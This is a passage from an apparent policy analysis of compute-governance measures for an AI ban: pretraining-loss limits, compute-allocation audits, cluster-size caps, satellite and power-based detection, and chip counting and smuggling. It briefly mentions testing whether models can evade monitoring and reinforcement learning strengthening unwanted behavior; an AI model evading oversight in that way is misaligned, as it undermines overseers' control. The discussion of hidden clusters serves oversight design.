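Overfeed.news reports that OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.70. If regulators set a limit at 0.70, developers starting from 0.76 would reach it in more than two and a half years at the old rate, but in under five months at the new one.

The new rate may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once, in a model known as Spud, around March 2026. If so, the steep line partly reflects a backlog of research. Anthropic's curve gives this some support. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear. Techkoll reports that this may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The philosopher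 Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

Two indices that combine scores on many benchmarks, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no matching break in early 2026. According to Techkoll, three METR researchers' tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use a long output, such as an extended chain of reasoning. Progress in this skill raises benchmark scores even if the pretrained model's loss hardly changes.

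### What reinforcement learning adds

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to Pachocki and raised three objections to using loss as a limit. The most damaging is that reinforcement learning can greatly increase a model's abilities without changing its pretraining loss. According to Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) and a Japanese news report, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Kaplan illustrated this with OpenAI's own models. The scores in this illustration come from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index.

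| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either, yet it scores 12 points below o3. A rule forbidding models with a loss below 0.89 would therefore have permitted o3 and forbidden the weaker GPT-4.5. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

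These are a few chosen examples. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to estimate how much progress a limit on loss would leave untouched. The analysis covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicts each model's capability score from the loss of its pretrained version and its release date. At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so the share of progress that did not depend on lower loss was

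6.9 / 13.3 ≈ 52%

with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the result carried over to the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would, especially if post-training and inference became the only ways left to improve a model.

Halving the speed may be enough for people who want time to work on safety, but a ban on AGI would also need to limit everything that happens after pretraining. The 52% figure may also be too low under a cap, because it comes from a period when developers were free to improve pretraining as well.

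Kaplan makes a related objection that if regulators limit pretraining, companies have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning. Faisal reports the concern that they would train smaller models and optimize them more heavily, which could be less safe. Reinforcement learning can also strengthen behavior the developer did not want. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has tested how companies would respond to a limit, but the incentive is easy to predict.

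### Making the test comparable

Kaplan also objects that a developer's choices about training and the format of the test can shift the measured loss. Even when nobody is trying to influence the result, one company's figure can't be compared directly with another's. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code and in their own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two loss curves but not their heights.

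The tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, is one source of the difference. Imagine two models that give the same overall probability to a file of code, with a total loss of 800. If one tokenizer cuts the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, the models' average losses are

800 / 1,000 = 0.80 and 800 / 800 = 1.00

although they predict the file equally well. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The scaling law gives an idea of how precise the test would have to be: a 1% error in loss is equivalent to an error of about 22% in compute, and a 5% error to nearly a factor of three.

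A shared test could remove much of this. Ivanov adjusted for the tokenizer and used only data from after the models' knowledge cutoffs, so that no model had trained on it. The results differed little across three data mixtures, covering web text, code and miscellaneous material. Individual data sets agreed less reliably, so a treaty body would want a broad test. It would keep the test secret and run it on the weights itself.

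Even with a perfect test, a very low loss would give an inspector good reason to stop a run, but a high loss would not show that the model is safe to permit. According to Faisal, Kaplan regards loss as a lower bound on a model's capability, not an upper bound. Ivanov likewise points out that a model can in principle score very badly and still be highly capable, because the test measures the probabilities a model assigns, not what it can do.

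Kaplan would keep sharing loss data but combine several measures: a capability index taken after post-training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is accelerating AI research. The drawback for a ban, as with any capability test, is that someone has to train the model first. Estimating the acceleration of research also takes expert judgment, so an automated monitor could not use it as a trigger.

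### Accounting for a company's chips

Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also use the time before a limit rises to find better ways of training. A limit on research compute addresses this more directly. Anthropic already publishes three measures of its own pace, including how it allocates its compute, and says it would expect the figures to change if companies agreed to slow down.

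Dean and Larsen describe how a company could report its allocation. The company would keep a database covering all its compute, measured in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour). Each entry would record the type of chip, the time, and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, it would also record the code and data, the agent that started the job, and any further jobs or agents it launched. For inference, it would record the model and whether the output later goes into training. An auditor could then trace a job started by an AI agent back to its origin.

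The company would next convert different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and use AI classifiers and human reviewers to sort the work into capabilities and everything else. It would also estimate idle time. Accounting for every GPU-hour is a useful safeguard because an auditor who has counted the chips can check whether the entries add up. A company with 100,000 chips, for example, would have to account for 33.6 million GPU-hours over two weeks.

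Dean and Larsen give an invented example of what a company under no limit might disclose:

| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Research and development that improves capabilities | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed back into training | 2% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Capabilities take up 66% of the company's compute, counting the first and third rows together. In the example of a company that has slowed down, capabilities take up 20% and serving customers takes up 51%.

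The company might publish such a breakdown every two weeks, with its methods, its conversion rates between chips, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects that it had classified as not improving capabilities, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If a share x of that compute really belonged under capabilities, the chance that the sample included at least one such project would be roughly

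1 − (1 − x)^30

The chance is 96% for a share of 10% and 45% for a share of 2%. For the 2% share, it rises to 91% after four disclosures with fresh samples. This assumes that a reader can recognize a misclassified project from its description, which may be the hardest part.

Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first report the figures in the safety framework they publish under California's SB 53, then move them to financial disclosures or another channel with real liability. They expect executives and directors who could be held liable for a false statement to check the figures carefully. An outside auditor would verify each disclosure, with an error of about 6% if Dean and Larsen's stronger auditing measures work as they expect.

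That error is tolerable for cutting the capabilities share from 66% to 20%, but too large for enforcing a ban. If the 6% applies to all of a company's compute, the auditor could misjudge the work of 60,000 chips at a company with a million H100-equivalents. At 40% utilization, those chips would reach the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 operations for a training run in less than twelve hours.

A percentage limit also allows more compute as a company's total grows. If the total grew 4.1 times in a year, the median growth that Kumar and Manning assumed for the whole industry, 20% of the new total would equal 82% of the old one, which is more than the 66% the company used for capabilities before the limit. A ban would therefore have to set the limit in H100-equivalents or GPU-hours.

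### What counts as capabilities work

Dean and Larsen count compute as capabilities compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety. This includes training more capable models, experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, and internal inference that supports any of these. A FLOP total for a finished model leaves out much of this compute. The European proposal for counting training compute, for instance, excludes failed runs and the generation of reusable synthetic data. An allocation limit would cover both, as well as the experiments behind an algorithm that no large run has used yet.

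Dean and Larsen admit that the boundary is hard to define precisely. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set three requirements for a definition. Restricting the activities it covers should substantially slow AI progress. The slowdown should hold even if companies adjust or relabel their work to avoid the definition. And reasonable experts should largely agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how useful it is.

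The simplest definition that meets all three would count everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower one because it lets companies use the rest of their compute for safety and for serving outside customers, which spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds up progress. If the boundary proves too hard to apply, they suggest dropping the exemptions for narrow safety research and narrow product development. A ban should probably begin without those exemptions, since a wrong exemption would do far more harm than it would under a voluntary slowdown.

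They also treat activities that use little compute as negligible. That makes sense for slowing companies that run enormous experiments, but it is less safe under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, because a few people with a small cluster might find a method that makes it possible to develop AGI within the cap.

### What an inspector needs to see

Pretraining loss and compute allocation both capture things that a FLOP count misses, but outsiders cannot observe either. To measure loss, an inspector needs the pretrained weights or a way to test the model on the company's machines. To audit an allocation, an inspector needs the job logs and enough knowledge of the research to dispute how a job was classified. Loss is better suited to automated monitoring, because software with access to a checkpoint can compute it without judging what the compute was for. Software could also collect the job logs, but people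 would still have to settle disputed classifications.

Companies have commercial reasons to limit this access. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI hesitated to publish its loss figures because they show competitors where it stands. Anthropic removed much of the evidence from METR's October 2026 assessment for a similar reason. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and a treaty's inspectors would need at least the same right. Even with access, inspectors could not settle every question. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also uncertain about it.

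Neither pretraining loss nor compute allocation helps find an undeclared project. A secret lab doesn't submit weights for testing, and its chips don't appear in any company's logs, so even a flawless audit of every known company would miss it. To find it, a monitor needs outside evidence, such as a large building full of connected chips or a record of who bought them.

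## What does a limit on cluster size catch, and what does it miss?

A limit on cluster size caps the combined speed of a set of connected chips. The chips need power, cooling and a building, so inspectors can look for these even when nobody has declared a project. The limit also sets a minimum time for any large training run.

### Speed multiplied by time

A cluster's total computation is its speed multiplied by its utilization and running time, so a developer under a speed cap has to wait longer to reach a larger total. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on this. It lets anyone keep up to sixteen H100-equivalents without monitoring, but owners of larger clusters must keep them in declared facilities that inspectors can enter.

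Sixteen H100s have a combined peak speed of about 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit. At 50% utilization, the time they need to reach the treaty's training cap of 10^24 FLOP is

8-bit: 10^24 / (0.5 × 3.17 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 731 days

16-bit: 10^24 / (0.5 × 1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 1.26 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 1,461 days

Inspectors should plan for the 8-bit figure, as MIRI does, because a developer in a hurry would choose the faster format. The treaty counts each 8-bit operation as a full operation, so switching to 8-bit doesn't lower the recorded total.

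The speed limit delays a forbidden run but doesn't prevent it, so someone has to find the cluster before the run finishes. The treaty's appendix lists how long such a run would take on clusters of different sizes and gives a schedule for registering clusters once the treaty takes effect.

| H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | day 1 |
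| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 731 days | year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | never |

Each deadline for clusters of 16 to 10,000 chips falls just before a cluster of that size could finish a forbidden run, which leaves almost no margin for finding one late. A cluster of 100,000 chips could finish within hours, so the authorities would have to know where it was beforehand, and the drafters want them to start tracking large clusters before the treaty takes effect. The treaty's main text gives each country only 120 days to locate and consolidate every cluster above 16 chips, although in the appendix the drafters expect the smallest ones to take two years.

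Better algorithms shorten the delay. If the compute needed for a given ability fell sixfold each year, then after three years sixteen H100s could do in about three and a half days what would have taken them two years at the start. If it fell threefold each year, they would need 27 days. A speed limit therefore has to fall over time, like a cap on total operations.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest building enforcement into the hardware, so that a large cluster shuts down automatically if it exceeds a threshold. Computing speed is a fairly good measure for this, since a control system can calculate it from the chips present without knowing what they are training.

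### The limit has to state a precision

The number of H100s needed to reach Executive Order 14110's reporting threshold for clusters, 10^20 operations per second, depends on the number format:

16-bit: 10^20 / (9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 H100s

8-bit: 10^20 / (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 50,500 H100s

A company with 60,000 H100s would be below the threshold by the first calculation and above it by the second.

The Commerce Department's proposed rule for carrying out the order, published in the Federal Register (2024), cleared up two other ambiguities. It counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, and it excludes gains from sparsity, a feature that raises a chip's advertised speed by letting it skip some of the zeros in a calculation. But the rule doesn't specify a number format, so the H100's rated speed can still differ by a factor of two, and the gap is larger for chips that can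 also use 4-bit numbers.

The draft treaty avoids this by rating chips on total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it is working with. For an H100, in trillions of operations per second:

16-bit: 990 × 16 = 15,840

8-bit: 1,980 × 8 = 15,840

The rating is the same in either format, so an owner can't change a cluster's size on paper by switching formats. A chip faster than an H100 counts as more than one H100-equivalent, which keeps the limit from loosening as hardware improves.

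### What a cluster shows from outside

An H100 draws about 700 watts. Koopmanschap and Barten allow roughly one kilowatt per chip to cover the whole facility, and describe what an observer could notice at different cluster sizes. The first and last rows below extend their ratio to larger and smaller clusters.

| H100s | Power | Cooling visible outside | Other users with a similar load |
|---|---|---|---|
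| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Aluminum smelters, desalination plants |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cryptocurrency mines, paper mills, other data centers |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, cold-storage warehouses |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of American businesses |
| 16 | 16 kW | Nothing distinctive | Small businesses of many kinds |

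Cooling equipment is the most useful clue. A facility with 10,000 H100s fits on about 2,000 square meters but needs cooling equipment normally found on much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. Smaller clusters are harder to spot, since the cooling for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

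Koopmanschap and Barten's evidence for how well satellites can detect data centers comes mainly from a classifier by Joshua Clymer. It found every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that level, the largest of which drew 3.2 MW. They acknowledge that this is a single open study. The study shows that detection is possible at about 10,000 H100s, and intelligence agencies may do better. It also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the facility. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out undetected clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

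Finding a data center doesn't reveal what it is for. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers satellite images unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others. Infrared images can suggest that a building is an operating data center, because constantly running chips and cooling may keep its temperature steady through the day. Inspectors would then have to visit to learn what it is used for.

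Electricity records also make large data centers easier to find than small ones. Worldwide, an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers draw more than 10 MW, which is few enough for a determined agency to investigate. An estimated 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 MW, and that excludes other kinds of business that use as much power. A data center draws nearly the same power day and night, which distinguishes it from most offices and shops but not from a cryptocurrency mine, and the United States has at least 137 mining sites. Utility records also miss facilities that generate their own electricity.

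A rule could set its limit in megawatts instead of FLOP/s. American policy already uses a megawatt threshold to encourage data center construction. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new load, enough to power about 100,000 H100s, can qualify for federal support. A meter can measure power directly, but a fixed power limit would allow more computing with each more efficient generation of chips.

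Purchases and people are better sources of evidence for smaller clusters. A data center needs many specialized components besides its chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests using suppliers' public statements and private records to find hidden sites. It also suggests that whistleblower programs and custody records for chips could work even if a developer split a project across fairly small clusters. Every site needs technicians and suppliers, although a smaller site employs fewer people who might report it.

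This evidence supports some of the proposed limits much better than others. *A Narrow Path* would prohibit clusters above 10^19 FLOP/s, almost exactly where satellite detection starts to become unreliable, and Aguirre would set the prohibition ten times higher. Their licensing thresholds, equivalent to about 100 and 1,000 H100s, are well below that point. MIRI's threshold of sixteen H100s is far lower still, and MIRI admits that it is too low for reliable monitoring. It works mainly as a legal duty to declare, and anyone who doesn't declare risks being exposed.

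### Where one cluster ends and another begins

Measuring a cluster's speed requires a rule about which chips belong to it. The Commerce Department's proposal covers machines that are "transitively connected" by data center networking faster than 300 gigabits per second. If machine A has such a link to B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster even if A and C have no direct link. The machines can be in different buildings.

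The executive order had used 100 gigabits per second, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) notes. A set of machines with 200-gigabit links could therefore count as one large cluster under the order but as separate machines under the rule.

The draft treaty defines a cluster more broadly. Chips form a cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if someone has networked them to work together. Chips in two buildings that share a training job are therefore one cluster, however slow the link between them.

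The first condition is the easiest to check, but it can catch people who have nothing to do with each other. The treaty gives the example of three standard servers in one building, each with eight H100s. Together they hold 24 chips, which exceeds the limit. Ownership isn't part of the definition, so three unrelated tenants with one server each would appear to need monitoring. The definition also covers every supercomputer, whatever its purpose, as well as military and intelligence data centers that may do no AI work. The treaty allows different inspection methods at the more sensitive sites, which could look unfair to countries whose sites receive closer scrutiny.

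The condition that chips work together is the closest to what the drafters care about and the hardest for an outsider to observe. An inspector can see servers in two rooms, but needs network records or job logs to establish that they are training the same model. This difficulty matters especially for low-communication training, in which separated groups of chips rarely exchange data.

Cloud computing complicates enforcement because one building can serve thousands of customers and one customer can rent chips in several buildings. The treaty avoids this problem by applying its limit to the physical cluster. A large cloud data center needs monitoring no matter who rents it, and inspectors check the work of all its customers. Enforcing a limit on each developer's computing power would require adding up what the developer rented from every provider.

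To do that, the monitor would need to know who the customers are. The executive order reproduced in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75* told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to make their foreign resellers verify foreign customers' identities. The resellers would also have to keep records of payment details, internet addresses and times of access. Such records could help show that two rented partitions belong to the same customer. A ban would also need them for domestic customers, and providers would need some way to compare them.

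### How much research fits in a small cluster

A limit on cluster size that prevents large training runs may do little to stop the research that makes small runs more powerful. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much hardware that research has needed.

Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, counting those inherited from earlier models in each series. They include new model designs, better ways of preparing data and methods for dividing a job among many chips. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used to train the models in the original paper's experiments, and recorded the speed of the hardware where the paper gave enough detail.

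The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a machine with eight older Nvidia chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. At the high end, one method for training across many chips used hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s.

Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. Most of these were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Because the new method would give the same answers as the old one, researchers didn't have to train a whole model to find out whether it worked, but they often needed many chips to test it at scale. A limit on cluster size would have blocked some of these innovations, which a cap on total operations would have missed.

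Even so, a limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. Capping total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have had a similar effect. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The estimate for cluster size is based on incomplete data, because Barnett's catalog gives a hardware speed for only 23 of the 36 innovations. Thirteen of those 23 used hardware no faster than eight H100s, and fifteen would fit within the treaty's limit of sixteen H100s. Ten of the other 13 innovations took at least 10^22 FLOP, so many of them probably used larger clusters. If none of those 13 would have fit on eight H100s, the share of innovations possible with eight H100s falls from 57% to 36%.

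The figures may also overstate what a cap would have prevented, because researchers facing one could have used their chips more efficiently or run them for longer. But they may understate it because the papers mostly leave out failed experiments and later tests in large models. Under a cap, someone might have invented a method without being able to learn whether it worked at scale. The catalog also excludes post-training and the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

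A limit set today may also restrict research more than past innovations suggest. Eight H100s are as fast as more than 90 of the machines on which researchers developed the transformer. Among the innovations Barnett studied, hardware speed grew by a factor of 2.14 a year, and the number of operations grew by a factor of 2.53 a year, excluding cases where it was negligible. If those trends continued, the median innovation in 2028 would use about 1,000 H100s, and the median number of operations would reach 10^24. A limit of sixteen chips would then interfere with much more research than it would have in the past, at least until researchers adapted. Barnett expects that scarcity could push them toward methods that need less compute to develop and work better in small models, which would most undermine a ban.

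A cap on cluster size can't replace research restrictions like those in the draft treaty, because those restrictions apply even to work on clusters small enough to escape monitoring.

### Sixteen chips or sixty-four?

A reader who commented on MIRI's proposal thought the limit of sixteen H100s was too low. The reader took 5 × 10^26 FLOP as the size of the largest training runs at the time and assumed 50% utilization and a rounded speed of 10^15 FLOP/s per chip. To repeat such a run, sixteen H100s would need

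5 × 10^26 / (0.5 × 16 × 10^15) = 6.25 × 10^10 seconds ≈ 1,981 years

The reader argued that because the largest runs had not caused a catastrophe, a treaty could safely permit clusters that would take about fifty years to match them. No ban is likely to last that long. Even with algorithms ten times as efficient as current ones, a cluster of 16 chips would need 198 years. A cluster of 64 would need about fifty, so the reader proposed 64 chips as the limit.

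MIRI replied that the disagreement came largely from the choice of target. The treaty is meant to prevent training runs above 10^24 FLOP, 1/500 of the reader's figure. MIRI also recommended assuming 8-bit arithmetic, which halves the 1,981 years to about 990. By the reader's reasoning, the limit would then be about 32 chips.

The tenfold allowance for better algorithms is the weakest part of the reader's case. Another commenter objected that algorithms had already improved more than tenfold in the past fifty years. At the sixfold yearly rate, a tenfold gain takes about fifteen months, and at the threefold rate about two years. The allowance would be reasonable for a fifty-year ban only if restrictions on research nearly stopped algorithmic progress.

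If 10^24 FLOP is the right cap on training, 64 chips are too many to leave unmonitored, because they could reach that cap in 183 days using 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization. Raising the limit to 64 chips would spare some universities and small companies from having to move their chips, but it would do little for detection. A 64-chip cluster draws about 64 kilowatts, which is still too small for satellite images or electricity records to reveal.

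The treaty proposal also discusses a lower limit of eight H100-equivalents, the capacity of a single standard server. That would double the time needed to reach 10^24 FLOP to about four years. But inspectors would then have to look for individual servers, and they already have no reliable way to find two of them.

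## Is counting chips simpler than counting operations?

Counting newly made AI chips is simpler than working out a FLOP total. Almost all of them come from a few factories, so a monitor can count them there before anyone trains a model on them, without seeing a developer's code or data. The count would include chips that end up in small clusters, which satellite images and electricity records cannot reliably reveal. Counting the millions of chips already sold is much harder, and even a perfect count would not show what users are doing with them.

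### Where to take the count

Companies such as Nvidia, Google and Amazon design AI chips but mostly leave the manufacturing to others. As Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains, nearly all of the world's supply passes through TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer. TSMC prints circuits onto silicon wafers, cuts them into dies, and packages each chip's dies together with high-bandwidth memory, which is fast and expensive.

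| Stage | Main companies | What an inspector could count |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML | Machines sold, and where they are |
| Chip fabrication | TSMC | Wafers |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Memory units shipped |
| Packaging | TSMC | Finished chips |
| Server assembly | Dell, Supermicro, Lenovo and others | Chips in each server, and who bought it |
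| Installation | Cloud and AI companies | Chips at each site |

Packaging is probably the best stage for the main count. Wafers are a poor guide to the number of working AI chips because some dies fail and similar production lines also make smartphone chips. After packaging, each chip is a separate object. Scher and colleagues say inspectors could recognize today's AI chips by their large memory and specialized circuits.

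Counts from the other stages could expose a false count. If the memory makers had shipped enough memory for a million chips and the packaging plant reported 900,000, someone would have to explain the difference. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a similar check, which compares the components implied by Epoch's sales estimates with other estimates of supply.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if tracking failed, governments could halt production at the few plants that make the chips. But Ascend chips from the Chinese company Huawei, about 6% of AI chips in 2025, come from a separate manufacturing chain, according to Epoch AI. Inspectors would need access to those factories too.

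### Converting chips into H100-equivalents

A raw count treats an old chip and a new one as equal, so most estimates convert chips into H100-equivalents:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (speed of one chip / speed of one H100)

Take Nvidia's A100, released in 2020. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 147,645 of them in early 2022 and rates them at 46,554 H100-equivalents, or about 0.32 each. The rating compares speeds in 8-bit arithmetic. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, and an A100 performs 624 trillion:

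624 / 1,979 ≈ 0.32

In 16-bit arithmetic both chips run at half speed, so the ratio stays the same. But the A100 reaches 624 trillion only with whole numbers. It doesn't support the 8-bit decimal format that developers use to train models on the H100, so it would have to do the same job in 16-bit:

312 / 1,979 ≈ 0.16

A thousand A100s therefore count as 315 H100-equivalents but would do the work of only 158 H100s in such a training run. At 50% utilization, they would need about 74 days to reach the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP, twice as long as their rating implies. The treaty's measure, total processing performance, also rates the A100 at 0.32 of an H100. The error is on the cautious side for a ban, because it overstates how well old chips train models.

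The rating also doesn't account for memory. Nvidia sold the A100 with 40 or 80 gigabytes, and both versions count as 0.32 H100-equivalents. Fifty of the larger version would stay within the treaty's limit of sixteen H100-equivalents but have about three times as much memory as sixteen standard H100s. Memory matters especially for running models. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

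Counting chips without converting them to H100-equivalents would be worse. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the TPU chips it supplies for Google, roughly 65% more than in the previous quarter. Their combined computing capacity doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer chips were also faster. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an estimate that only 40% of the growth in training compute came from using more chips, while about 27% came from faster chips and about 33% from longer training runs. Conversion corrects for faster chips but not for longer runs, because a count of hardware can't be used to determine how long a run will last.

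### How many chips exist, and who has them

No public register covers the world's AI chips, so researchers estimate the total from sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* relies on company revenue, disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Most of its 90% intervals extend about a factor of 1.5 above and below the central estimate. It tracks only the five largest chip designers and does not subtract retired chips.

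Those five designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips by late 2025. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) puts the world's AI computing power at around 20 million H100-equivalents. The two totals are similar because fast new chips roughly offset slower ones. According to Epoch AI, the computing power added each quarter has increased about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so the stock at the end of 2026 is probably much larger.

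Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It estimates that Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total. If those five companies opened their inventories to a monitor, it would have a record of most of the world's capacity. About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips.

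The rest is harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten start from 20.2 million chips, although their figures appear to be H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's data link 15.7 million of these to named companies. Another 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners, and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers.

Fewer chips still have a known location. Epoch AI has identified the facilities that house about 15% of the total, but its researchers used public sources and looked only for large sites, so that figure overstates the problem. A government could require owners to report where their chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave around a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That limit is not reassuring, because a cluster that large could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 17 minutes.

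### Smuggled chips

Smuggling is the best available test of how well governments can control where chips go. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, yet Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million) into the country by the end of 2025. That is about 3% of the world's capacity and a third of China's. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) earlier gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone.

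Epoch AI estimated its figure in two ways. It added up publicly alleged cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. It also multiplied the estimated number of sellers in China by the number of chips each handled. The results, about 530,000 and 700,000, are close enough to be mildly encouraging, but both depend on guesses. The first method assumes that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, a rate based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

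A chip register could help reveal when chips are unaccounted for. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Comparing these numbers doesn't show where the other 50,000 or so went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

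Inspecting chips only once, at installation, is also weak protection. A broker known as William arranged an order of 2,400 chips, large enough that Nvidia sent staff to check the installation, but Epoch AI lists those chips among those that smugglers diverted and resold in China.

Server makers' records may be unreliable too. American prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company that sent most of them to China. According to Epoch AI, this was the largest such indictment as of April 2026.

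Inspectors enforcing a ban would have to take even small amounts of smuggling seriously. If one buyer had gathered 1% of the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's median estimate into a single cluster, it could reach 10^24 FLOP in under two days.

### Finding old chips and following new ones

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, owners first declare their clusters, and the authorities compare these declarations with several years of sales records from chip makers, server makers and distributors. If a company bought 500 chips and declared 200, investigators can interview its technicians or inspect the building. Foreign inspectors would check samples of the sales records, since countries will suspect each other of hiding chips.

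Governments could also pay owners to move their chips into monitored facilities and let them keep using the chips remotely. Governments could buy broken chips so that nobody repairs them in secret, and run sting operations against smugglers.

Each country would submit a register of its clusters within 120 days, listing the chips' type, number, location, connections and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips, except in an emergency. A broken chip would stay on the register until officials certified its destruction, so that owners couldn't hide working chips by reporting them as scrap.

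Inspectors would monitor new chips from fabrication to installation, and any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The treaty's Executive Council could also cap annual production, so that no country could build up a large stock and then withdraw.

Chips outside any cluster are the weak point. The draft requires only "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, because its drafters expect few such chips to remain once authorities have catalogued the clusters. That looks optimistic given the smuggling estimates. Inspectors would already be at the packaging plants, so registering every new AI chip there would add little work and would provide a starting record for any chip that later went missing.

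Barnett thinks new production is much easier to track than chips already sold, and warns that smuggled chips may lack the records investigators normally follow. Governments that expect a ban might also stockpile chips beforehand.

A factory register would soon cover most of the world's capacity, even if no one found the old chips. If the total stock grew 2.5-fold a year, 60% of it would be less than a year old. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They are right, at least for a cap as low as theirs, because old chips may be more than adequate for a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP even if they are useless for competing at the frontier.

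### Registration and location checks in law

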